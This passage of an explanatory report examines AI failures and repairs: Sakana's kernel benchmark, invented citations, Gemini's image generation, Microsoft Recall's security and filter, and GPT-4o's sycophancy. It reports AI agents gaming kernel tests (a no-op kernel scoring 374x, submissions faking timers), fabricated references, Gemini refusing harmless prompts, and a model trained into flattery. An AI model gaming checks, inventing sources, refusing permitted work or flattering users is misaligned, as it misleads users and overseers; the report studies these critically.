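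This is a much better response than a promise to improve, but the public record is incomplete. The amended February paper credits @main_horse, but the AI CUDA Engineer's old web address now leads to a page for Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. That page contains only the paper's abstract and does not mention the company's 100x claim or its withdrawal.

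Later work suggests that even the corrected speedups depend heavily on the comparison. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on the original benchmark, not on robust-kbench. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged a 1.43x speedup under the usual rules. The researchers then switched on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which takes one line of code, and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The average fell to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch, but the hidden tests also caught incorrect kernels. One was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but the original test used no negative numbers, so the kernel could return its input unchanged and still score 374x.

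It is unclear how much of Sakana's 1.49x would remain after the same change to PyTorch. Exploits also remain common. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for kernels, automatic checks rejected 14.5% of submissions from AI agents for exploits. Some had replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times. The true share may be higher, since the figure includes only exploits that the checks caught.

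### Fixing a test and fixing a product

Outsiders could expose Sakana's error within days because claims about kernels are unusually easy to check. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes what such a check needs, including a reference calculation, a permitted margin of error and a repeatable way to measure. With these, anyone who has the same chip can run the kernel and compare the results.

The hardware also limits how fast a kernel can run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, which takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work. These checks are exact only for the inputs tested,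 as the kernel with the 374x speedup shows.

Nothing similar exists for accurate science writing. Two good reviews of the same field may have almost no sentences in common, so a program cannot check Galactica's article by comparing it with a correct one. An article can also mislead without containing a false sentence, for instance by describing a successful drug trial and leaving out two that failed. Judging whether an article is misleading takes an expert, and experts disagree.

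Sakana's repair was also unusual because it changed the test and not the language models, which came from other companies. A company normally learns more about its product from a better test, but the product stays the same. If Scatter Lab had adopted a stricter definition of "safe", Luda would have given the same replies. But fixing Sakana's test also fixed part of the product, because the AI CUDA Engineer used the test to choose which kernels to keep and imitate. Once the test rejected a fake kernel, the system stopped building on it.

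The models could still look for other loopholes. The Stanford lab warns that after developers patch old exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. Veit recommends confirming, before relying on a test, that it rejects a program that passes the basic checks but is known to be wrong. This might have helped Sakana, for which a kernel that does nothing would have been a good test case.

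Changing a test also makes old and new scores incomparable. A company that replaces its test and its product at the same time cannot tell which change affected the score unless it runs the old product through the new test.

### Invented references since Galactica

In science writing, the existence of a cited source can be checked almost as precisely as a kernel. Nobody seems to have measured how often Galactica's demo invented sources, but an early figure exists for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after Meta closed the demo. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented.

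AI models still hallucinate citations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2026 and reports hallucination rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for references.

Assistants that search the web seem to do better. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. If an address did not work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if they found no copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. The archive misses some real pages, so some of the addresses counted as invented may have been real.

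More elaborate research did not guarantee better references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%. It cited about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained around 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research system invented only 3.5% of its addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system. Four other OpenAI models could search, but none of the dead addresses they cited had an archived copy, which suggests that they sometimes wrote addresses without using the search results.

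Rao and colleagues also tested a remedy by giving three models a tool that checks whether an address works and letting them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% may be too low, since the same paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude, although most of a sample of these were accessible. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead.

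This remedy works much like a filter, except that the model can replace what the filter rejects. It doesn't require the model to recall the literature more accurately. Combined with search, it is close to what Taylor and colleagues left to future research in 2022.

Invented references have therefore probably become rarer in assistants that search and check. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Walters and Wilder counted papers, Rao and colleagues counted web addresses, and neither study covers the newest models. Even when a cited paper or web page exists, it may not support the assistant's claim.

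## Google Gemini's pictures of people

Almost anyone could see what was wrong with the pictures that Google's chatbot Gemini drew in February 2024, whereas most readers could not have spotted an invented reference in one of Galactica's articles. Google had added an image generator to the chatbot, then still called Bard, at the start of that month. Users soon found that it changed the race or sex of people in historical scenes. Quartz reported pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. A request for a pope produced a woman and a Black man, and a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king produced a female ruler and men of several races. Tom's Hardware described a widely shared example in which a user asked for a portrait of America's Founding Fathers and got a Native American man, an Asian man and two dark-skinned men.

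Gemini also refused some harmless requests, much as Zo had refused to chat about a bar mitzvah. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and left the rest of the chatbot running.

### Google's explanation

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The post appeared on 23 February, within days of the pause.

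One cause was the way Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a particular historical setting. The other cause was that the model had become too cautious over time, treating some innocuous prompts as sensitive and refusing them.

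Raghavan's post is franker than Microsoft's or Scatter Lab's first statements, and it describes the over-correction clearly. But he did not explain what "tuning" involved, which could have meant retraining the model or adding instructions to users' prompts. Nor did he explain why Google's tests before the launch had missed such an obvious fault, or how often it occurred. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, but did not guarantee that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive pictures.

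### How an added instruction changes a picture

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a program may rewrite a user's request and add details before the image model draws it. Many image generators work this way. For example, the program might expand "a medieval English king" to "a medieval English king in a stone hall, with people from diverse racial groups". The image model receives only the longer text, with nothing to mark which words were the user's, so it draws what the full text describes. Adding racial diversity would do no harm to a request for "a doctor", because a doctor could be of any race.

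Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which races or sexes each group included. They then prompted two image models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the openly available Stable Diffusion, to draw each group with and without an added sentence asking for diversity, and used a classifier to label the faces. They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people.

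The paper's main measure of accuracy was how often the picture and the historical record agreed on whether each of seven racial groups was present. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without the added sentence and between 56% and 57% with it, depending on the wording. Its pictures already showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the record supported, and the added sentence raised this to 2 or more. Stable Diffusion also became less accurate, but by a smaller amount.

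The absolute scores are rough because a language model compiled the historical record and the classifier makes mistakes. Two people checked a sample of the record and found about 93% of it correct. These errors affect the pictures both with and without the added sentence, so the comparison between the two sets is more reliable than either score.

Because the starting score was low, many of Gemini's historical pictures might still have been wrong if Google had only deleted an instruction to show variety. Pictures of doctors and nurses might also have returned to the stereotypes that the instruction was meant to counter.

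Wan and colleagues also tried a better remedy, in which a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added the answer to the prompt before DALL-E 3 generated the picture. With the request for diversity still in place, accuracy rose to about 69%, which is higher than with no added text. So accuracy and variety conflict mainly when one instruction applies to every request. A system that first checks whether the request has a historical answer can give up much less of either. However, the benchmark contains only historical groups, so these results cannot show how much variety the remedy would leave in pictures of an ordinary doctor.

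### The return in August 2024

Three days after the post-mortem, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said that Google hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Google announced its return six months later, on 28 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The fault may have been harder to correct than Hassabis expected, or Google may have decided to wait for its next image model.

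That model, Imagen 3, went to all Gemini users, but pictures of people did not. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, they would come first to paying subscribers and business customers, in English, as an "early access version". Google would not support:

- photorealistic pictures of identifiable people
- pictures of minors
- excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

On 6 November, Android Authority (2024) reported that a free account still could not produce a picture of even "two random people dancing". Google later made pictures of people available to free users too.

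Most of these restrictions have little to do with the February failure. Raghavan wrote that month that Google had tuned the first version to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* nevertheless presented the ban on identifiable people as a new guardrail and contrasted it with the deepfakes users were making with Grok. The ban might prevent a false portrait of George Washington, but it would not prevent an inaccurate picture of a Viking or an unnamed German soldier.

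The limit on who could use the feature probably mattered more, because fewer people could find a failure and post it. The lack of a second scandal that autumn is therefore weaker evidence that Google had fixed the feature than it would have been if everyone had regained access at once.

The possible repairs were the new model, Imagen 3, and some unspecified "technical improvements". Raghavan had distinguished the Gemini app from Google's underlying models and blamed the way Google tuned the app's image feature. If he was right, replacing Imagen 2 might not have fixed the problem, while correcting the tuning could have fixed it without a new model. Google did not explain what it had done to the tuning.

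### What Google measured

As evidence, Google's announcement listed the technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and "clear product principles". These are sensible steps, but the announcement gave no results from any of them.

Google published figures on demographic range elsewhere, in its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024). The report describes a test in which Imagen 3 and Imagen 2 each generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. A group separate from the developers ran the test, with prompts that Google kept out of training. The group sorted the faces by apparent sex, age and skin tone, with skin tone rated on the Monk scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

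| Share of pictures | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Faces that looked feminine | 30% | 36% |
| Feminine faces that looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Masculine faces that looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

A second internal test measured the share of prompts for which every picture was in the same category. That share fell from 50% to about 15% for sex, but only from 26% to 20% for skin tone.

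This is better evidence than Scatter Lab's single safety score, because it has a baseline, held-out prompts and a clear description of what Google counted. Imagen 3's pictures still skewed towards light skin and men, but less than Imagen 2's did.

The figures measure nearly the opposite of the fault that led to the withdrawal. In February, Gemini's pictures showed racial variety where there should have been none. A model that drew every group as racially mixed, including the Founding Fathers, could do very well on a test about professions. The baseline is also doubtful. In this comparison, 71% of Imagen 2's faces were in the three lightest skin tones, so it was probably the plain model, without the tuning that had caused the fault in Gemini. The Imagen 3 team warned that products using the model might perform differently from the version it tested.

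The report gives no figures for historical accuracy. Red-teamers looked for historical inaccuracies, among other problems, and Google assessed their findings qualitatively. A separate investigation checked for people who did not match the request, including requests that named a group defined by history or culture. This seems to be the right test for pictures of popes and Vikings. The report gives the result in one sentence, which concludes that the model "matched user expected behavior". It does not provide the prompts, the number of pictures or the share that were wrong. Google does not appear to have published a failure rate for historical pictures anywhere else.

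The Imagen 3 team also published no figure for how often the new model, or Gemini with the new model inside it, refused harmless prompts. The team recognised that a model could comply with every safety policy by refusing every request, and that such a model would be useless. Google paid outside groups to test Imagen 3 before its release, using methods they designed themselves. They reported to Google's internal teams, so the public cannot use their findings to judge the relaunch.

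### Tests by outsiders

Journalists reported the original failure widely, but few seem to have checked the fix. *Imagen 3 vs. DALL-E 3*, a comparison of image generators, repeated the request for the Founding Fathers and concluded that the issue "appears" to have been resolved. It tested only that prompt, the one Google was most likely to have checked, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have drawn other historical groups, such as a Tang dynasty court or the crew of a Portuguese caravel.

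A broader test of historical pictures would be feasible. *Synthetic History* (2025) describes one for scenes of people carrying out an activity in a given period. A language model lists objects that might wrongly appear, such as a wristwatch in a seventeenth-century kitchen, and turns each into a question about the picture. A program can then use the questions to check thousands of pictures. The researchers tested openly available models, not Gemini. They also found that models associate periods with styles, and one drew eighteenth-century scenes as engravings without being asked to.

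A large independent audit examined demographic range, though in a later model. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, which Google released in August 2025. Balestri, a researcher at the University of Bologna, ran four prompts 400 times each, producing 1,600 pictures. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic", and specified nothing about the person. Balestri ran the same test on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

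| Classifier's label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the zeros. If Gemini's model drew a Black person in one of every 500 pictures on average, the probability of seeing none in 1,600 would be only about 4%. There is more reason to doubt the racial labels, because they come from software that guesses race from a face. When Balestri measured skin colour directly, the Google model's faces were darker and more varied than OpenAI's, averaging roughly 4 to 5 on the Monk scale. Some of that came from make-up and warm lighting. So the model's range was probably somewhat wider than "95.9% white" suggests, but it was still narrow, and its bias towards young women is hard to dispute.

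The audit is consistent with Google having fixed the inaccurate Vikings by giving up on variety, but it doesn't establish that. Google had changed its image model more than once since 2024, and Balestri reached this one through the developer interface, which may lack instructions that the Gemini app adds. The audit also contains no historical prompts, so it can't show whether accuracy improved as variety declined. It does show that this model fell well short of the aim Raghavan had set out, since a user who repeatedly asked it for "a person" would have received almost nothing but young, light-skinned women.

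Nobody seems to have tested the same version of Gemini on historical prompts, open prompts and harmless prompts that it might refuse, and published all three results. Such a test would be needed to settle the question.

### Gemini's newer image models

Google has replaced the model several times since the relaunch. Imagen 4 had taken over in Gemini by June 2025, followed by Nano Banana that August and Nano Banana Pro in November. The newest version, Nano Banana 3, arrived on 8 December 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing*, reported that it is open to all Gemini users aged 18 and over, including those who don't pay. The results for Imagen 3 and the first Nano Banana may not hold for Nano Banana 3.

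One later change could help with historical accuracy. According to documentation quoted by Willison, Nano Banana Pro can use Google Search to verify facts before generating an image. Wan and colleagues tested a similar remedy on DALL-E 3. Google presented the search feature as a general one, with examples such as weather maps, rather than as a fix for the 2024 failure.

Google has also relaxed its approach to real people. In 2024 it refused to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. By November 2025, Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* advertised that the model could preserve the resemblance of up to five people when combining images. This is useful for family photographs, but it removes some of the protection the 2024 rule offered.

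Tests of Nano Banana Pro soon produced another kind of historically false picture. *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (Ricker, 2025) described how easily journalists got the Gemini app to draw a second shooter at Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was assassinated. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested the model for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked for images to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and the model produced images for all 30.

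In February 2024, Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures for people who wanted accurate ones. Users asked Nano Banana Pro for inaccurate pictures, so better historical knowledge would not have prevented them. Google would have needed a filter or a restriction to stop them, and either could bring back the refusals of harmless requests that Raghavan had apologised for.

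## Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, a feature of Windows 11, on 20 May 2024. Recall takes a snapshot of the user's screen every few seconds, reads the text in it and adds it to a searchable timeline. Someone who remembers looking at a red sofa, but not on which website, can type "sofa" and get back to the page. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI. The AI processing happens on the PC, and Microsoft says it never receives the snapshots.

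Recall's problem was the record it kept, which could include every password, bank statement and private message that appeared on the screen. Tay and Gemini had instead embarrassed their makers with the text or images they produced.

### The first version

Researchers who tried Recall before its launch found that it stored the text from the snapshots in an unencrypted database. MacRumors (2024) reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had automated the extraction of everything a user had viewed, although Microsoft had claimed that nobody could take the data remotely. Beaumont also tested Recall with an off-the-shelf "infostealer", malware that collects valuable data. *1st June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as writing that Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to act, by which time the malware had already taken the Recall data. Another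 researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that demonstrated the same weakness.

Microsoft described the snapshots as encrypted, probably meaning that Windows encrypts the whole disk. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. A critic quoted in Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* made much the same objection.

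Recall was also on by default, so people could build up such a record without choosing to. Windows Central's *Under pressure from privacy advocates, Microsoft agrees to filter passwords* called its lack of a filter for passwords or card numbers a "glaring security oversight".

Microsoft responded in two steps, both recorded in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June it promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to require a sign-in and to encrypt the search database. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it withdrew the general release and said that members of its Windows Insider testing programme would get Recall first.

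Recall returned to testers with Snapdragon PCs on 22 November 2024 and to those with AMD or Intel PCs on 6 December. General release began on 25 April 2025, more than ten months after the withdrawal. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) still called Recall a "preview" and said it would not reach the European Economic Area until later that year.

In the relaunched version, Microsoft's main fixes were to rebuild the way Recall stores and opens snapshots and to add a filter meant to keep the most sensitive ones from being saved.

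### Protecting the stored snapshots

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published on 27 September, describes the new design. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user chooses to turn Recall on and registers a face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system.
2. Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key. A security chip in the PC helps protect the keys.
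3. When the user opens Recall, Windows Hello checks that it is the right person.
4. An "enclave", an isolated area of memory, decrypts the snapshots and carries out the search. A layer of software beneath Windows keeps other programs out of the enclave, even those with an administrator's rights.
5. The enclave sends the results to the Recall window. After a while the permission expires, and the user has to sign in again.

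These changes rebuild the software around Recall's AI models without altering the models, so they differ from fixes such as retraining a chatbot or rewriting its system prompt.

As evidence, Microsoft said its own security team had spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in. It also said an outside security company had carried out an independent review and penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. But Microsoft did not name the company, link to a report or describe any findings, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers considered malware already running in the user's account, which was how Beaumont's data was stolen. Until Microsoft publishes the findings, the outside review is little better as public evidence than an internal test without figures.

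When Microsoft brought Recall back to testers, it took the more useful step of inviting security researchers to examine the new design through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws (*Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2024).

That December, the journalist Avram Piltch ran some simple checks on Recall for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. Recall asked permission before it saved anything. In the spring, researchers could read the database with a common viewing program, but Piltch could open neither the new database nor the snapshots outside the Recall app. These checks confirmed two of Microsoft's promises, at least against an ordinary user.

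The sign-in check was weaker than it first appeared. Windows Hello required a face or fingerprint during set-up but afterwards accepted a four-digit PIN. With the PIN, Piltch could view the timeline from another computer through a remote-access program. Microsoft had disclosed the PIN fallback, which was meant to keep people from losing their data if a sensor broke. But a partner or colleague is more likely to know someone's PIN than to copy their face. Piltch got in the same way again in August 2025, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*.

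### TotalRecall Reloaded

In March 2026 Hagenah sent Microsoft a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, that targets the new design. He later published it. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he found the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid". The weakness he found is in the last step, when the enclave sends its results to the program that displays them. That program runs outside the enclave and has few protections. Malware in the user's account doesn't need administrator rights to exploit this. It can wait for the user to sign in, then copy the decrypted snapshots and text as they pass through.

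Microsoft reviewed the report for about a month and closed the case on 3 April. It said the behaviour was within Recall's documented design and was not a vulnerability. It also pointed to the time limit on each sign-in and the limits on repeated queries, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

Microsoft is right about the documentation, since its 2024 post described the Recall window as running outside the enclave and as "untrusted in this architecture". Malware with this much access could also take its own screenshots without Recall, but those would only show what the user did after the infection, whereas through Recall it can get everything saved before then. In the same post, Microsoft also said that the design restricts malware from trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, but Hagenah's tool does ride along. A time limit offers little protection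 if a program can copy the whole history before the limit expires.

Two smaller findings are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's description. Hagenah said that a program could extract screenshots and read some of the details stored with them without a Windows Hello sign-in, and that it could delete Recall data from a standard account. Microsoft had written that snapshots are available only after the user signs in. In its reply, as reported by iTnews, Microsoft addressed only the main attack.

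Even so, the new storage is clearly better than the old. In 2024, malware only had to copy an unencrypted file. Now, malware using Hagenah's main method can get the full contents only after the user signs in, although Pureinfotech reports that his tool can prompt the sign-in by opening Recall itself. Hagenah's praise for the encryption is better evidence than the unnamed company's review, because he was trying to prove Microsoft wrong and published his work.

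Eleven days before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office still strongly urged its Windows administrators to disable Recall, according to GeekWire (2026). When GeekWire asked Microsoft in April 2026 about its plans for the feature, the company pointed to the posts of September 2024 and April 2025. Neither post contains test results for the security fixes.

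### The filter and how it works

Recall's filter, which is on by default, is meant to stop it from saving the most dangerous snapshots. If the filter always worked, strong storage would matter less. In September 2024, Microsoft said only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers. By November, Microsoft said that when Recall detects such details, it "won't save or store those snapshots". The later statement sounds stronger, but it covers only the details that Recall detects.

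Microsoft gave no figure for the filter's accuracy and cited no outside test of it. Instead, it relied on the filter's technology, which, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, is also used in Purview, a product that companies use to find confidential data in their files.

Purview's methods help explain what happened in the tests. Microsoft's training page *Introduction* describes how the software looks for a pattern, then for supporting evidence such as keywords or a checksum, and checks how close together they are. A checksum is a digit calculated from the other digits. Card numbers contain one, so a program can usually tell one from a random string of the same length. American Social Security numbers have nine digits and no checksum, so the program depends more on nearby words. A password can be almost anything, and without a label it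 may look like any other word.

Microsoft publishes a list of more than 150 types of information that the filter detects. Most are identity, tax, driving licence or bank account numbers from particular countries, or card numbers, passwords and access keys for Microsoft's cloud services. The list does not include bank balances, medical diagnoses or love letters, so even a filter that caught everything on it would let Recall save much that people consider private.

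### Two tests by the same journalist

Piltch tested both the filter and the storage in December 2024, and again for the technology site The Register, which published the results on 1 August 2025. For the second test, he used a Lenovo laptop running the generally released version of Recall. BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025) and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025) give the fullest summaries of that test.

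| On the screen | December 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card form on a real website | Skipped at two online shops | Skipped on a Microsoft page |
| Card form on a test page | Saved, despite the words "enter your credit card number below" | Saved once words such as "Enter payment information" were gone |
| Card number in Notepad | Saved, despite "Capital One Visa" next to it | Not reported |
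| Social Security number | Saved from a loan form in PDF | Skipped in Word after "My SS#", saved after "Soc. #" |
| Passwords | Saved from Notepad | Skipped at PayPal, saved from an unlabelled list |
| Bank pages | Not reported | Account and routing numbers skipped, balance and deposits saved |
| Photo of a passport | Not reported | Skipped, but saved in part when a window covered some of it |

In December, most of the information was invented, but Piltch repeated the test with a real card number of his own and got the same result. This matters because a made-up card number might have the wrong checksum, in which case the filter would be right to ignore it. Social Security numbers have no checksum, so an invented one doesn't raise this problem.

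The December examples were designed to test the filter, but they reflected ordinary computer use. People do fill in loan applications on their computers and keep passwords in text files. When Piltch asked Microsoft for comment, the company referred him to its November post, in which it had promised to keep improving the filter and asked users to report anything the filter missed.

The August test suggests that the filter relies on telltale words. Recall left out the card details when a page contained words such as "checkout" and "payment", and saved them when those words were missing, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords*. The pair "My SS#" and "Soc. #" also suggests this. Piltch conceded that it might be unfair to expect software to recognise a card number without such clues. But someone with a list of passwords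 already knows what it is and has no reason to write "passwords" at the top.

Piltch ran both tests, and comparing them suggests some improvement. In December, Recall saved the card details on his own web page and in Notepad even though they were explicitly labelled. By August, labels usually seem to have been enough to prevent this, and Tom's Guide reports that the filter excluded "most instances" of Social Security numbers. BornCity quotes The Register's verdict as "good, but not good enough".

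The comparison is limited, though, because Piltch changed the examples between tests. The Social Security number was in a PDF in December and in a Word document in August, and the web pages had different wording. To find out whether the filter had improved, he would have needed to run the December examples again, along with held-out ones. The published accounts also don't give a failure rate for either test, so they show that the filter missed some common kinds of sensitive information, but not how often it would do so on a typical person's PC.

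Some of the August results also depend on what counts as a failure. Recall worked as designed when it saved the page with the bank balance and left out the account number, because balances are not on Microsoft's list of information to filter. The filter failed on the unlabelled passwords, which are on the list. A customer might be equally upset by both, but Microsoft could correct the first only by changing what it promises to filter.

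Neither test seems to have measured how often the filter skips harmless screens. Microsoft could make it skip every screen with a nine-digit number, which would catch Social Security numbers however people label them, including as "Soc. #". But the filter would then also skip invoices and parcel tracking pages, which are the sort of thing people use Recall to find.

### Why the storage is easier to check than the filter

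Encryption works the same way whatever a snapshot shows. If no other program can open a saved snapshot of a cat, a snapshot of a passport in the same store should be equally safe, so a tester doesn't have to think of every kind of private document. The amount of testing depends on the number of routes to the data, which include the files on the disk, the keys, the enclave, the sign-in and the program that displays the results. There are few enough of these for one capable person to examine, as Hagenah did.

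How the filter handles the snapshot of the cat tells us nothing about how it will handle the passport, and even a result on a fully visible passport tells us little about one that is partly covered. Piltch made this point after the August test, when he wrote that people store and refer to personal data in too many ways for any software to catch them all. Microsoft could close Hagenah's main route to every snapshot at once by protecting the program that displays them, whereas adding "Soc. #" to the filter's keywords would fix only one abbreviation.

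The filter also has to catch nearly every sensitive snapshot, because a thief might need only one. If a card number or password appeared in 20 of a user's snapshots each day and the filter blocked 99% of them, Recall would still save about 73 in a year.

But a structural fix is not easy to certify, because reviewers can overlook an attack route and may disagree about which attackers the design is supposed to stop. Hagenah and Microsoft largely agree on what his tool does but disagree about whether Microsoft had promised to prevent it. A published review that clearly listed the attacks it covered might have settled that question before the relaunch.

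Recall also excludes some content without having to recognise what is on the screen. It does not save copy-protected films, or private browsing windows in supported browsers. Another program tells Windows that this content is off limits, so anyone can check the exclusion by opening a private window and looking at the timeline afterwards. One commenter quoted by Schneier took the exclusion for films as proof that Microsoft's engineers understood the danger of recording everything. Another described Recall as "default allow", meaning that it records whatever is not on a list of exceptions.

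Users can add to that list by blocking a particular app or website, such as their bank's. This is more dependable than the filter because Recall only has to recognise the address. However, Microsoft notes that a blocked site's name can still appear in a snapshot of the browser's open tabs or history, and its content can appear if another site embeds it. Blocking the bank's website also doesn't protect a statement that the user has downloaded as a PDF.

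Microsoft is now testing an app that, unlike Recall, does not record the screen automatically. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes it as a searchable memory that contains only what the user chooses to save. People could still save something they later regret, but the app would not need a filter to try to identify which of thousands of screens are private. However, it can't find the red sofa unless the user saved the page. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, says that Microsoft apparently still plans to roll Recall out further after making some changes.

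## ChatGPT's flattery, and the model OpenAI later held back

OpenAI removed a flattering version of ChatGPT in five days because it could restore the previous version. Microsoft took more than ten months to bring Recall back because it had to rebuild how the feature stored data. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night, and on 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

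The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. A sycophantic chatbot may praise a poor essay, accept a false claim because the user seems attached to it, or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A chatbot can be polite without being sycophantic, for example by gently warning a user that a business plan will lose money.

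In its second post-mortem, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. This was worrying because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen much less of a year earlier. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem.

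### How the update taught the model to flatter

To train each update, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. What the model learns depends on how heavily OpenAI weights each signal.

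The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a plan to open a shop that will clearly lose money, and the model writes two replies, one that points out the problem and one that praises the plan. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattering reply scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on the ratings.

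| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Once the thumbs count for more than 37.5% of the total, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still prefers the honest reply.

The same numbers show why testing each change separately may not reveal the problem. Suppose the thumbs start with a weight of 10%, and each of three changes adds ten percentage points. Any one change leaves the honest reply well ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply in front. OpenAI similarly said that its update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought each might have contributed to the problem once they were combined.

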